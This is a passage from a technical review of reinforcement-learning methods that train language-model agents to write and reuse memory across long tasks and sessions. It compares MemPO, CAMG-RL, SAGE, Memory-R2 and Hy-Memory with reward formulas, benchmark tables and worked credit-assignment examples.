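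Ordinary search was a much stronger baseline. When Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B the eight passages closest to the question, it scored within five points of MemAgent at every length up to 896,000 tokens, and slightly higher than MemAgent at 224,000. Each score appears to be based on 128 questions, so one question is worth 0.8 points and gaps of two or three points mean little. MemAgent's lead was clearer at the two longest lengths, at 8.6 and 6.3 points.

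One of its failures shows how an overwritten memory can lose a fact before it is needed. The agent had to find the headquarters of a company that once employed Sachin Warrier, an Indian singer. By chunk 60, it had filled its memory with the headquarters of irrelevant companies, including a Canadian pizza chain. At chunk 289, it read that Tata Consultancy Services is based in Mumbai and added this to the end of its notes, where the length limit cut it off. The agent made room by tidying its memory at chunk 317, but the fact was already gone. When it read in chunk 433 that Warrier had worked for Tata, its memory no longer included the company's location.

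### Rewarding the summary itself

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPO*, kept MEM1's design of a summary rewritten at each step and added a reward for the summary. They ask how likely the model would be to produce the correct answer if it had only the question and the new summary, and subtract the corresponding probability given the preceding steps:

$$R^M_t = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{summary}_t) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{steps before } t)$$

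If the earlier steps make the correct answer 60% likely and the summary makes it 40% likely, the summary has lost useful information and its reward is −0.2. The trainer normalises these rewards within the group to get a memory advantage. Tokens in the summary receive this advantage plus the usual one for the whole rollout, and all other tokens receive only the usual one. Training can therefore penalise a good summary in a failed rollout less than the rest of that rollout.

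Li and colleagues also used GRPO to train a model that keeps its full transcript, a comparison that the MEM1 experiments lacked. The table gives F1 scores on combined questions answered with Wikipedia search.

| | 2 questions | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEM1 | 47.7 | 26.5 | 18.8 | 19.0 | 19.6 |
| GRPO, full transcript | 54.6 | 38.3 | 29.8 | 19.0 | 11.0 |
| MemPO | 56.5 | 42.8 | 34.3 | 30.5 | 24.2 |

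The model trained with the full transcript beat MEM1 on tasks with up to six questions, tied with it at eight and lost at ten. This supports the idea that a running summary helps mainly on long tasks. The comparison isn't entirely fair to MEM1, because MemPO and the full-transcript model first learned from about 10,000 examples generated by GPT-4.1. Those two are better matched, since Li and colleagues gave them the same examples, with the summaries removed for the full-transcript model.

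They also trained a version that wrote summaries but got no reward for them, and it did worse than MemPO. On ten-question tasks, its summaries made the correct answers less likely over the first ten steps, while MemPO's made them more likely. This suggests that the added reward improves what the agent keeps. The reward is based on comparing each summary with the answer to the current question, so the agent gets no reward for keeping a fact that is useful only for a later task.

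### What developers have disclosed

Coding agents often run out of context before finishing a task. The usual remedy is *compaction*, in which the model summarises the transcript and continues from the summary, much as MEM1 does but less often. In November 2025, OpenAI described its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model natively trained to work across multiple context windows by compaction. OpenAI discussed long single tasks and did not explain how it rewarded the summaries.

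Some developers have been more open in their research. Yu's team includes researchers at ByteDance's Seed group, and most of Li's team works at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. Both teams explain how they assign credit for a final answer to earlier summaries. But their experiments used small Qwen2.5 models, so they show little about how either company trains its commercial assistants.

### One task is not several sessions

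Like agents with memory across sessions, all of these agents lose their transcripts and depend on what they wrote earlier, but their summaries last only as long as the task. When MEM1 gives its answers, its internal state disappears, and the next task starts with nothing. *Uni-Mem* (Xia, Tang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly classes MEM1 and MemAgent as methods for "compressed working states", separate from methods that build an external memory.

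These agents also know the question while they write their summaries. In the allergy experiment, knowing the question made it much easier to choose what to keep. Even in MEM1's combined tasks, the agent sees every question at the start. If it saw the second question only after answering the first, it would have to guess what might matter later, as a memory writer does between sessions.

Training on a known question could even make an agent neglect later sessions more. MemAgent earns its reward by keeping what it needs to answer the question and dropping the rest to save space. An agent that carried this habit into everyday use would discard a passing remark about penicillin while helping someone with a shopping list. Extending the training task to a thousand turns wouldn't help if the question was still visible throughout.

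*Memory-R2* provides some evidence on how these agents handle conversations. It reports an F1 score of 26.55 on LoCoMo for MEM1, below the 30.61 for Mem0, which is not trained to manage memory. The gap is hard to interpret because *Memory-R2* does not explain how MEM1 was run or whether it was retrained, and it takes the Mem0 score from Memory-R1, which divided the conversations differently. Scores can also differ considerably between research groups. When Xia and colleagues retested the released Memory-R2 model on LoCoMo, its judge score was 71.3, compared with 81.0 in the original paper.

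*Mem-T* (2026) offers a clearer test, because it used MEM1, the 7-billion-parameter model that Zhou and colleagues had trained. MEM1 scored 25.7 on LoCoMo, against 43.7 for Mem0 running on Qwen3-4B. On HotpotQA, one of the question sets it had trained on, MEM1 beat every untrained system. On LongMemEval it answered 19% of questions correctly, while Qwen3-4B with no memory system answered 38.8%. MEM1's skill at summarising for a known question clearly didn't carry over to remembering conversations, though the comparison can't show that its training did harm, because the underlying models differ.

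*Memory-R2* reports a LoCoMo judge score of 71.5 for MemAgent, much higher than Memory-R1's 61.5. But MemAgent is normally given the question while it reads. If the Memory-R2 team ran it that way, it could use the question to select relevant details from the start of the conversation. An assistant that worked like this would have to keep every old transcript and reread them all whenever its user asked something new.

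## Building training episodes that span several sessions

In *Learning to Remember*, MemAgent scored 55.4% on LongMemEval when it could see the question while writing its memory, but only 7.6% when it had to compress the same conversations without the question. To practise writing memory for needs it can't yet see, an agent needs training episodes that include later sessions.

### What to clear, what to keep and what to count

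Designers of multi-session episodes have to decide what to clear between sessions. Clearing the transcript makes memory necessary, but anything else that persists, such as a half-filled shopping cart or an edited source file, can record earlier work just as a note does.

In *MemGym*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that some tasks only seem to need memory, because the agent can find the facts again in a code repository or already knows them from pretraining. They found the second problem when they built research questions that depend on facts from earlier searches. Frontier models scored 0.70 to 0.85 from pretraining alone. After the researchers replaced real names and numbers with invented ones, models without memory scored close to zero.

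In one design below, the memory bank holds program functions instead of notes. The next choice is whether a later session starts from the agent's own bank or from a prepared one, as in Memory-R1. A prepared bank gives every sample the same starting point. If each rollout carries its own bank forward, a bad write can cause a later failure, so the reward can discourage such writes. However, the rollouts then reach later sessions with different memories, which makes them harder to compare.

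Later tasks have to depend on information from earlier ones, or a good note would have no effect on the reward. The kind of information they need should also vary, since an agent that always needs a colour will learn to write down only colours.

Finally, the designer chooses how many sessions count towards the reward for one memory write. If the trainer scores the actions in each session only by that session's result, a note written in session 1 gets no reward for helping in session 2, even if the two sessions run in a row. In the toy case, *g* would still be 0.

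### One memory bank, many questions

The agent in *Learning to Remember* reads a long text or conversation in chunks, one per memory session. In each session it can add, update or delete titled entries in a memory bank, and it ends by rewriting a short core summary. The software then clears the session's tool calls and their results, so only the entries and the summary carry over. After the last chunk, the same model answers questions in separate sessions, one question per session, all using the same memory bank.

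For each text, the trainer samples 16 complete runs through the chunks, which produce 16 different banks. It then asks the same $M$ questions of every bank. The reward for memory session $k$ in run $i$ is

$$R_{\text{mem}}^{i,k} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} r_{\text{outcome}}^{i,j} + 0.5\, r_{\text{tool}}^{i,k}.$$

Here $r_{\text{outcome}}^{i,j}$ is the score on question $j$ when the agent answers it using run $i$'s bank, and $r_{\text{tool}}^{i,k}$ is the share of valid tool calls in that memory session.

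Suppose one run's memory bank leads to eight correct answers out of ten and another's leads to five. If all the tool calls are valid, every memory session receives a reward of 1.3 in the first run and 1.0 in the second. If 40% of the calls in one session of the first run are invalid, that session receives 1.1 while the others still receive 1.3. As in Mem-α, every session in a run receives the same score for the answers (0.8 in the first run), however little it contributed.

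Averaging over several questions reduces the noise in the toy case. If the agent answers half of all questions correctly, the standard deviation is 0.5 for a single answer and about 0.16 for the average of ten independent answers. Averaging also reduces the undeserved credit a memory bank gets when it happens to contain the one fact someone asks about.

The trainer compares each memory session with all the others in the update. It compares each answer only with the 16 answers to the same question, so a hard question doesn't make every attempt at it look bad. This grouping seems to help, since the full system averaged 75.9% across 13 benchmarks, compared with 70.0% for a version with one global group.

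The same agent averaged 59.7% without reinforcement learning. But the reader in this system can also search the original text, so the reward depends less on good writes to memory. A version trained with reinforcement learning but without the memory sessions averaged 62.6%. Building a memory bank therefore added about 13 points on average, but only 2.4 on LoCoMo and 2.8 on LongMemEval. On both, a standard search of the text beat the full system by about eight points. The memory bank helped far more on TREC-Fine, where the agent has to learn categories from labelled examples, raising the score from 28% to 75%.

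The researchers built the Ledger-QA benchmark to test agents on questions that search handles badly because no passage contains the answer. A language model writes dated conversations in which a user mentions purchases, along with a hidden record of each transaction. A program then computes answers, such as total spending, from the record. The agent has to keep a running account to answer reliably. An agent trained on other data could already do this to some extent, and training on Ledger-QA improved the results.

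### Six purchases for one customer

In *Learning to Remember*, the agent has to answer a question in every later session. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) built episodes in which the agent has to act in later sessions too. Their Coding Agent Memory Gym (CAMG) contains four environments, and they call their training method CAMG-RL. The agent's memory is a folder of ordinary files, which it reads and edits with the same shell commands it uses for programming.

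In the Shop environment, an episode consists of six purchases for the same customer from a simulated online store, made across separate sessions. A wrong purchase ends the episode. Later requests depend on earlier ones. For example, a customer might choose a black phone case over a grey one in session 1, then ask in session 4 for curtains in a colour that fits their earlier choices. In some of the eight types of dependency, a newer preference replaces an older one. In others, the agent has to combine two earlier facts or remember what the customer ruled out.

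Luo and colleagues made the episodes in pairs. The two episodes in a pair have the same later requests and products, but differ in an earlier choice that determines which product is correct. For example, an agent that ignores the earlier sessions and picks the same curtains in both episodes can be right in only one.

After each correct purchase, the software asks the agent to write a checkpoint file, CONTINUATION.md, of at most 8,192 bytes. The software then clears the browser, the cart and the transcript. The customer, the budget, the purchase history and the agent's files carry over. The new context names the checkpoint file but doesn't include its contents, so the agent has to open the file to read them.

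This procedure prompts the agent to write something, but the software checks only that the agent changed the file and didn't leave it empty. In a run from another environment, the agent saved the suggested template without filling in the placeholders, and the software accepted it.

In one successful Shop episode, the customer has $410 to spend on cake mix, frosting, food colouring, sprinkles, a cake topper and cookies. The agent finds a chocolate cake mix and tries to save a note, but the folder doesn't exist. It creates the folder, writes down that the cake is chocolate, and buys the mix. It then writes a checkpoint with the purchase, the $310 left, the location of the note and the next step. The software clears the context. The agent opens the checkpoint, finds a cream cheese frosting, notes the flavour and buys it. It continues like this until it makes the sixth purchase on turn 35, out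 of a maximum of 42.

The checkpoints contained mistakes. The one before session 3 listed choosing a cake base as the next task, although the customer wanted food colouring. The one before session 6 included a plan to buy another cake topper, but the agent then bought cookies. All six purchases were correct anyway, so success in an episode doesn't prove that the notes were accurate or that the agent needed them.

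#### How a later purchase rewards an earlier note

CAMG-RL uses PPO with a discount of 1. It also sets to 1 a parameter that controls how much the advantage relies on observed rewards instead of the value network's predictions. The predictions for later steps then cancel out, and the advantage of the response at step $t$ is

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{u=t}^{T} r_u - V(h_t),$$

before the trainer normalises it. The sum is all the reward from that step to the end of the episode, and $V(h_t)$ is the value network's prediction from the context visible at the time. A write in session 1 can therefore get credit for a purchase in session 6 at full value.

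Each of the first five correct purchases adds 1/7 to the return and the last adds 2/7, for a total of 1. A wrong purchase subtracts 0.01. An agent that records the colour of the phone case and goes on to complete all six purchases gets a return of 1. An agent that has no note and picks the wrong curtains in session 4 keeps 3/7 from the first three purchases and loses 0.01, for a return of 0.42. The note therefore raises the return by 0.58, or by about 0.29 if the agent would have guessed the right curtains half the time without it. Writing a note in Shop carries no penalty, but it uses one of the 42 turns.

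The other three environments are closer to MEM1's setting. In Coding the agent repairs software, in DeepResearch it answers a question by searching documents, and in AutoResearch it builds a machine-learning model. Each episode is one task. The context is cleared automatically when it fills up, but the task description stays in view. The reward comes mainly from hidden tests, a judge's verdict on the answer or the quality of the submitted model. Luo and colleagues describe this as learning from task reward, but a failed checkpoint write also lowers the reward by 0.1 in Coding and 0.02 in DeepResearch.

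#### What rose from 17.4% to 54.4%

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 12,800 episodes across the four environments. For comparison, they also trained with two other methods on the same environments. CompactionRL trains the model to summarise its own context, and AgeMem gives it six memory tools. The table shows success rates in per cent on 128 test tasks per environment.

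| | Shop | Coding | DeepResearch | AutoResearch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.6 | 10.9 | 36.7 | 10.2 | 17.4 |
| Untrained, with Mem0 | 15.6 | 14.8 | 37.5 | 10.9 | 19.7 |
| AgeMem | 16.7 | 26.6 | 28.1 | 29.7 | 25.3 |
| CompactionRL | 97.5 | 19.5 | 50.8 | 24.2 | 48.0 |
| CAMG-RL | 97.1 | 26.6 | 55.5 | 38.3 | 54.4 |

When Luo and colleagues trained each method five times, CAMG-RL still outperformed CompactionRL, averaging 55.3% compared with 47.1%. CAMG-RL also raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a separate benchmark of software repairs, from 7.6% to 15.8%.

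Part of the rise in the Shop score from 11.6% to 97.1% must come from the agent learning how to shop in this store and how to save a checkpoint, rather than from better memory. The score is the share of the six purchases that the agent completes, so the untrained model completed only 0.7 per episode on average. At least 30% of its episodes must therefore have ended without a purchase, and at least 65% before the second. The first purchase doesn't depend on anything earlier, so poor memory can't explain the failures to complete it.

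The average across environments is an even weaker measure of memory. The software cleared the trained agent's context about five times per episode in Shop but only 0.38 times in AutoResearch. Most AutoResearch episodes therefore never lost their context, yet success there nearly quadrupled.

CompactionRL did as well as CAMG-RL in Shop without using memory files, which suggests that the multi-session episodes matter more there than the form of the memory. But AgeMem trained on the same episodes and reached only 16.7%. Luo and colleagues think AgeMem's special tools were too unfamiliar to the model. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen actions that the agent tries, so longer episodes help little if the agent rarely makes a valid write.

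### Rewarding a saved skill when a second task uses it

Agents can also save methods. In *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025), Wang, Yan and colleagues, mostly at Amazon, trained an agent to write small program functions and reuse them in later tasks. Their method, SAGE, uses AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps such as Spotify and Gmail. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios of three, with similar instructions but different simulated users.

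Each training episode contains two tasks from one scenario. The agent starts the first with an empty library. It usually writes and runs a function instead of calling the apps directly. It can save any function that works. The second task starts with a new context and the saved functions.

In one example, the agent first has to message a user's parents and siblings who have no Venmo account. It writes five functions, including one that finds contacts by relationship and one that checks for Venmo accounts. In the second task, it has to send a similar message to siblings and roommates, and it does so by calling the same five functions.

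Let $r^1$ and $r^2$ be the ordinary scores on the two tasks, from 0 to 1. Let $b$ be 1 if the agent completes the second task using a function saved in the first, and 0 otherwise. The rewards are

$$R^1 = r^1 + \mathbf{1}[r^1 = 1]\, b, \qquad R^2 = r^2 + b.$$

An agent that completes both tasks earns a reward of 2 for each if it reuses a function, and 1 for each if it doesn't. If it fails the first task, it earns no bonus for that task, even if a function it saved there is useful in the second.

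The trainer computes the advantage for each task separately, from $R^1$ for the first and $R^2$ for the second, so $r^2$ itself never affects the reward for actions in the first task. Only the bonus links the two tasks. It rewards successful reuse without checking whether the agent would have succeeded anyway.

Wang and colleagues tested two alternative rewards. One gave each task only its own score, so neither task's result affected the other's reward. The other added 1 to both rewards whenever the agent completed both tasks, whether or not it reused anything. They also trained an agent without a library. The table gives results on AppWorld's standard test set, where completing a scenario means completing all three of its tasks.

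| | Tasks completed | Scenarios completed | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 |
| Bonus when both tasks succeed | 67.9% | 56.6% | 15.7 |
| Each task's own score only | 69.8% | 55.4% | 13.1 |
| GRPO, no library | 69.2% | 51.8% | 16.4 |

Extending the reward across tasks seems to help, but the evidence is modest. The test set has only 56 scenarios, so the 5.3-point gap between SAGE and the version with separate scores amounts to three scenarios. Removing SAGE's bonus also removes the reward for using a function in the second task, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect on saving. The bonus for completing both tasks did little to encourage reuse. Wang and colleagues suggest that early in training the agent often completed both tasks without using a saved function, so this bonus reinforced working without the library.

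With an empty library, the trained SAGE agent still completed 71.4% of tasks, but only 54.8% of scenarios, and it needed 16.0 steps per task instead of 12.1. Most of its ability to complete an individual task therefore doesn't depend on memory. The library makes the agent faster, and it accounts for about two thirds of SAGE's lead over GRPO on whole scenarios.

These results depend on two kinds of help. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained to imitate 1,129 examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Wang and colleagues skipped this step, SAGE completed only 25.6% of scenarios. In the main tests, the software showed the agent only functions from the current scenario. Searching for similarly worded tasks instead worked almost as well, at 60.1%, partly because tasks in the same AppWorld scenario have nearly identical wording. Searching for functions by their content lowered the result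 to 56.0%.

### Why long episodes are hard to start with

When Wang and colleagues trained on three tasks in a row instead of two, scenario completion fell from 60.7% to 54.8% and the agent generated 75% more text, even though the test scenarios also contain three tasks. They give two possible reasons. The agent writes most of the useful functions in the first task, so later tasks give it little practice at creating new ones. The rollouts' libraries also differ more by the third task, which makes comparisons between rollouts noisier.

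Errors also accumulate. Suppose an inexperienced agent has a 10% chance of losing a given entry in each later session. It still has the entry 43% of the time after eight sessions, but only 3% of the time after 32. At that length, nearly every early write looks useless, even the good ones. If the agent first learns to lose only 2% of entries per session, an entry survives 32 sessions about half the time, and good early writes can lead to reward.

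*Memory-R2* lengthens the training episodes in stages. It trains a memory writer on LoCoMo conversations cut to 8 sessions for ten epochs (passes through the training data), then on 16 sessions for five epochs and 32 sessions for five more. Each later stage starts from the previous stage's version of the writer that did best on a separate validation conversation. Questions about every session are answered from the memory bank as it stands after the last session, so in the final stage the writer is rewarded for storing a fact from session 1 only if the fact is still in the bank 31 sessions later. A further method assigns credit by comparing alternative writes from the same starting bank.

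The researchers also trained a writer on 32 sessions from the start, with the same amount of compute. Its F1 on the validation conversation rose to 0.47 and then fell to 0.27, while the staged writer's F1 settled at around 0.50. The share of required evidence missing from its bank rose from below 10% to 72.1%, while the staged writer's share stayed below 7%. The directly trained writer's bank grew and then shrank erratically, while the staged writer's bank grew steadily from 194 entries at the end of the first stage to 483 at the end of the last.

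Training started well and then collapsed, which doesn't quite match the arithmetic above, since that predicts the agent would struggle to learn anything at first. *Memory-R2* attributes the collapse to early errors that spread through later sessions and corrupt the memory bank. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other kinds of training instability.

The comparison may also exaggerate the benefit of training in stages. On the test conversations, the directly trained writer scored 24.1 and the staged one 49.7. The lower score suggests that the researchers tested the direct version after its collapse. If they had stopped training at its peak, the gap on the validation conversation would have been only about 0.03. They used two conversations for training and one for validation, so a different choice of conversations could have changed the result.

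Shop may have the same curriculum built in. A wrong purchase ends the episode, so early in training the agent mostly practises the first session, and it reaches later ones only as it improves. The agent also receives a reward after each purchase rather than only at the end. These two features may explain why CAMG-RL could train on six-session episodes from the beginning.

### The cost of longer episodes

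Agent episodes are already expensive. Xu and colleagues found that, at list prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a coding episode in SWE-Gym cost $2.10, with a median of 55 turns and 700,000 input tokens. Episodes in three other environments cost between $0.15 and $1.50. At the SWE-Gym price, the 12,800 episodes used to train CAMG-RL would cost about $27,000.

Research groups avoid most of this by training small open models on their own hardware. Luo and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model in 19.6 hours on eight GPUs, six for training and two for generating rollouts, or about 157 GPU-hours in total.

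Much of the input in a long episode is earlier transcript that the model rereads at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens and the software doesn't reuse earlier computation, the model reads 1.83 million tokens over 60 turns in a single session. If the same turns are split into six sessions of ten, with the transcript cleared after each, it reads 330,000 tokens plus whatever it retrieves from memory. Clearing the context therefore offsets part of the computation that extra sessions add.

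The sessions in an episode have to run in order, since each one depends on the memory left by the one before. In SAGE, generating the same number of rollouts takes about twice as long with two tasks per episode as with one. Episodes of different lengths cause further delays, because in a simple setup every GPU waits for the slowest rollout to finish. CAMG-RL avoids this by updating the model while other episodes are still running, though some of the data then comes from a slightly older version of the model.

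The number of sessions also grows in proportion to group size. *Memory-R2* samples 16 rollouts per conversation, so one conversation requires 128 writing sessions in the first stage and 512 in the last. For a text with ten chunks and ten questions, the design in *Learning to Remember* requires 160 memory sessions and 160 question sessions. Adding another question requires 16 more short sessions, whereas building a new set of memory banks would require another 160 memory sessions.

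## Deciding which earlier write earned the reward

For example, an agent might write one note in each of two sessions and later answer a question that needs both. It earns a reward of 1 if both notes are good and 0 otherwise. A trainer using GRPO samples four rollouts, and each combination of good and bad notes comes up once. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Rollout | Session 1 note | Session 2 note | Reward | Advantage of every token |
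|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | Good | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | Good | Bad | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | Bad | Good | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | Bad | Bad | 0 | −0.58 |

B's first note is as good as A's, but this update makes that note less likely. B also gets the same penalty as D, which got everything wrong.

The signal is still right on average. The two good first notes average +0.58 and the two bad ones −0.58, so with enough rollouts the agent would learn to write good first notes. But it needs more rollouts as sessions are added. If each note is good half the time and the reward requires eight good notes, one rollout in 256 succeeds. A group of 16 then contains a success only 6% of the time, and in the other groups every advantage is zero. Asking many separate questions of each memory bank, as Mem-α does, makes the reward less strict, but every write in the rollout still gets the same score.

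C's second note is as good as A's, but C also began session 2 with a bad note in its bank, so the four rollouts were no longer attempting the same task. GRPO still compares them as if they were. *Memory-R2* calls this comparison unfair and describes the resulting credit as noisy or biased. The problem is mostly noise, because the group mean hardly depends on what any single rollout does in session 2, and a baseline like that doesn't change the average update. The effect of an unlucky starting bank like C's averages out over many groups, but after 30 sessions there is much more of this noise to average out.

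### Rerunning one session from a shared bank

Memory-R2, released in May 2026, addresses both problems with a method called LoGo-GRPO, where "LoGo" stands for local and global. One 7-billion-parameter model extracts facts from the conversation and manages the memory bank. A much larger frozen model, GPT-OSS-120B, answers the questions during training.

The trainer first sorts the questions by the session that contains their evidence. Call the questions for session $t$ $Q_t$. After rollout $i$ has gone through all $T$ sessions, its writes in session $t$ receive the global reward

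$$r^{G}_{t,i} = \text{QA}\big(M_T^{(i)}, Q_t\big) - \lambda\,\text{Comp}\big(M_T^{(i)}\big).$$

$M_T^{(i)}$ is the final bank, QA is the average F1 score on the questions, and Comp penalises a bank that grows too large. The trainer normalises this reward across 16 rollouts, separately for each session.

For the local reward, the trainer selects each session with probability one half. It picks one of the rollouts, restores that rollout's bank as it stood just before the session, and runs the session four times. Rerun $j$ receives

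$$r^{L}_{t,j} = \text{QA}\big(M_t^{(j)}, Q_t\big) - \lambda\,\text{Comp}\big(M_t^{(j)}\big),$$

where $M_t^{(j)}$ is the bank at the end of that session. The trainer compares the four reruns only with each other. They all started from the same bank, so any difference in score comes from what the agent wrote in that session.

Suppose each note in the four-rollout example has its own question. The global reward for session 1 is then 1 for A and B and 0 for C and D, which gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. B's good first note gets credit, and so does C's good second note in session 2. Sorting the questions therefore fixes this example without reruns. Reruns matter when the inherited bank affects how well a session can go, for instance when a false entry from session 1 distorts the answers about session 2. Reruns from C's bank would compare only notes written with the same flawed bank.

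The original question, which needs both notes, is harder. If the trainer assigns it to both sessions, the global advantages are the same as in the table. Reruns of session 2 from A's bank separate good notes from bad ones cleanly, but from C's or D's bank they all fail. Reruns of session 1 also all fail, because the trainer asks the question before session 2 has supplied the other fact. (F1 gives partial credit, so in practice some signal might remain.)

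The trainer measures the local reward right after the session, so the reward doesn't account for later sessions overwriting what the agent stored. A rerun that puts a fact into an entry that session 9 will overwrite still gets the full local reward.

The global reward does reflect the loss, but it can penalise the wrong session. In the Memory-R1 example, the manager deleted the note about the dog Buddy when Andrew adopted another dog, Scout. Under LoGo-GRPO, a question about Buddy belongs to the session that introduced him, so the deletion lowers that session's reward even though its note was fine. The session that deleted the note isn't penalised unless a question draws on both dogs. The local reward has the same gap, since it also uses only the current session's questions. The prompt partly compensates with an instruction never to drop a stored fact unless a new one contradicts it.

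Continuing every rerun to the end of the conversation would solve the timing problem but require many more session runs. With 32 sessions, the local reruns add about 64 session runs per conversation, and the full reruns would add more than 1,000.

In the ablation, LoGo-GRPO scored an F1 of 49.67 on LoCoMo and plain GRPO scored 46.62. The bank was missing 6.7% of the required evidence with LoGo-GRPO and 10.2% with plain GRPO. The difference in F1 is well above the variation between three runs of the full system, which had a standard deviation of 0.6, but it is the smallest effect among the ablations. Letting long outputs count for more in the loss lowered F1 by 6.1 points, and using separate models for extraction and management lowered it by 5.4. *Memory-R2* doesn't specify whether the plain GRPO version also sorted its questions by session, so the reruns may not account for the whole three-point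 difference.

Memory-R2 also beat Memory-R1, with an F1 of 50.60 to 43.14 and a judge score of 81.0 to 61.5, when both used 7-billion-parameter models throughout. However, the Memory-R1 scores come from the original paper, which trained on 152 questions instead of 328 and tested on a different selection of conversations. Memory-R1 also left fact extraction to an untrained model. When the Memory-R2 team trained only the manager, F1 fell by 4.3 points, a larger drop than removing LoGo-GRPO caused. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about credit assignment. Better evidence that the writer learned something useful comes from a test with the same untrained 7-billion-parameter reader, where F1 was 26.4 on banks from the untrained writer and 45.2 on banks from the trained one.

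### Tracing an answer to the text it came from

A trainer can ask more questions and record where each answer's evidence came from, instead of running sessions again. Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026) did this at Tencent in *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B*, using a writer with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. The writer works inside the existing memory systems Mem0, MemOS and Tencent's own Hy-Memory. It first learned their formats by imitating a larger model's word choices and was then trained with reinforcement learning.

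The trainer cuts each session into chunks of about ten turns and groups up to five consecutive chunks into a window. Eight rollouts start from copies of the same memory bank, and each writes to its own copy as it goes through the window. A frozen reader then uses each finished bank to answer questions, and a frozen judge grades the answers.

Some of the questions are probes, which test facts that were new in one chunk, such as an exact version number or whether a sentence was negative. A language model wrote the probes after reading the chunk and a list of facts from the two chunks before it, so that it could tell what "that project" referred to. When Fei and colleagues gave it the whole history instead, its facts became vaguer. With only two chunks of context, each extracted fact contained 59% more numbers. (A few probes check for material that the writer should have left out.)

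Other questions need facts from several chunks. Each comes with a list of the required facts and the chunk that introduced each one. The judge sees this list, though the reader doesn't, and grades how much of each chunk's evidence the answer recovered. The score for a rollout's writes at chunk $t$ is

$$s_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t} p_k + 2\,o_t - 0.3\,b_t.$$

Here $p_k$ is the average score on the probes for chunk $k$, $o_t$ is the average evidence grade for chunk $t$ on the multi-chunk questions, and $b_t$ is a penalty for enlarging the bank.

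Suppose Andrew mentions Buddy in chunk 1 and Scout in chunk 4, and the reader is asked to name his dogs. If it answers only "Scout", chunk 4 gets a grade of 1 and chunk 1 gets 0. This is fair if the writer never recorded Buddy. But if the writer recorded him in chunk 1 and deleted him in chunk 4, the grades are the same, so chunk 1 is blamed for a mistake made in chunk 4. As with Memory-R2's global reward, credit is traced to where the fact entered the conversation, which may not be where the writer lost it. Answering some probes requires both a new state of affairs and the one it replaced, and these probes could put some of the blame on chunk 4.

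Fei and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to zero, which reduces the sum to $p_t$, the probe score for the chunk itself. With $\gamma = 1$, the first chunk of a window would receive the sum of five probe scores, four of them about text the writer had not yet seen. That would bring back much of the noise they wanted to remove. Setting $\gamma$ to zero is less drastic than setting *g* to zero in the toy case, because it affects only the probes. An early chunk still earns credit when its fact helps answer a multi-chunk question, but a write earns nothing for making a later fact easier to store.

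The trainer then computes a separate advantage for each chunk position by normalising the eight rollouts' scores at that chunk, so one rollout can be rewarded for its second chunk and penalised for its fourth. In the four-rollout example, probing each fact separately would give B's first note +1 and its second −1.

The eight rollouts share a bank only at the start of a window, so they enter later chunks with different banks. At the end of the window, the trainer keeps the bank with the highest total score, discards the other seven, and starts all eight rollouts of the next window from that bank. This limits how far the banks can diverge, but it also means the writer trains on banks somewhat better than those it would usually produce in use.

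The window also limits which writes the reward can credit. The trainer updates the model after each window, so if a mistake in window 1 causes a wrong answer in window 6, the update for window 1 is already finished. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that such errors "cannot receive retrospective gradient". By window 6, all eight rollouts have inherited the same mistake, so it tends to lower all their scores together and cancel out of the advantages. Questions can mention facts from earlier windows, but the writes that stored those facts earn no credit.

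Five chunks are about 50 turns. A note about penicillin that becomes useful months later can be rewarded only within those 50 turns, and only if someone generated a question about it. Training can still teach the writer to keep such facts, much as Memory-R1's immediate questions did, but it can't show which facts turned out to matter later.

Fei and colleagues tested the writer on six benchmarks in each of four memory systems, using a fixed 20% of the questions. The training did not include EverMemOS.

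| Memory system | Trained writer | Claude Opus 5 | Base model before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 54.02 | 53.43 | 40.20 |
| Hy-Memory | 60.55 | 60.53 | 50.39 |
| MemOS | 50.51 | 50.50 | 49.05 |
| EverMemOS | 56.89 | 54.04 | 50.98 |
| Average | 55.49 | 54.62 | 47.66 |

The trained writer has only 3 billion active parameters, so matching Claude Opus 5, a commercial model from Anthropic, is a good practical result. Its lead of 0.87 points is less meaningful, since about four fifths of it comes from EverMemOS and the margins on Hy-Memory and MemOS are 0.02 and 0.01. The gap varies much more on individual benchmarks. The trained writer scored ten points below Opus 5 on LoCoMo questions in Mem0 and more than eleven points above it on a travel-planning benchmark.

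None of this shows that the credit method works. Fei and colleagues ran no ablation that compared chunk-level advantages with window-level ones, or that compared traced credit with a single score shared by every chunk. They also give no benchmark scores for the model between imitation and reinforcement learning, so either stage could account for most of the eight-point gain over the base model. One of their bugs suggests that the method could easily stop working without anyone noticing. When the software lacked the record linking text to chunks, it gave every part of the rollout the same score, and training continued without an error.

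Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Mem*, had published a simpler form of tracing in January. They follow the search results. Each entry in the bank carries the number of the step that wrote it, so when the reader retrieves five entries and answers correctly, the trainer divides the credit equally among those five. If a conversation has $T$ steps, the reward for step $t$ is

$$r_t = (1-\beta)\frac{R}{T} + \beta N_t,$$

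where $R$ is the average score on all the questions and $N_t$ is the part of it that the trainer traces to entries from step $t$. With $\beta$ at 0.5, half the reward is shared equally and half follows the evidence. Suppose there are ten steps and one question, which the reader answers correctly using five entries, two of them from step 3. Step 3 earns 0.25, and a step with no retrieved entries earns 0.05.

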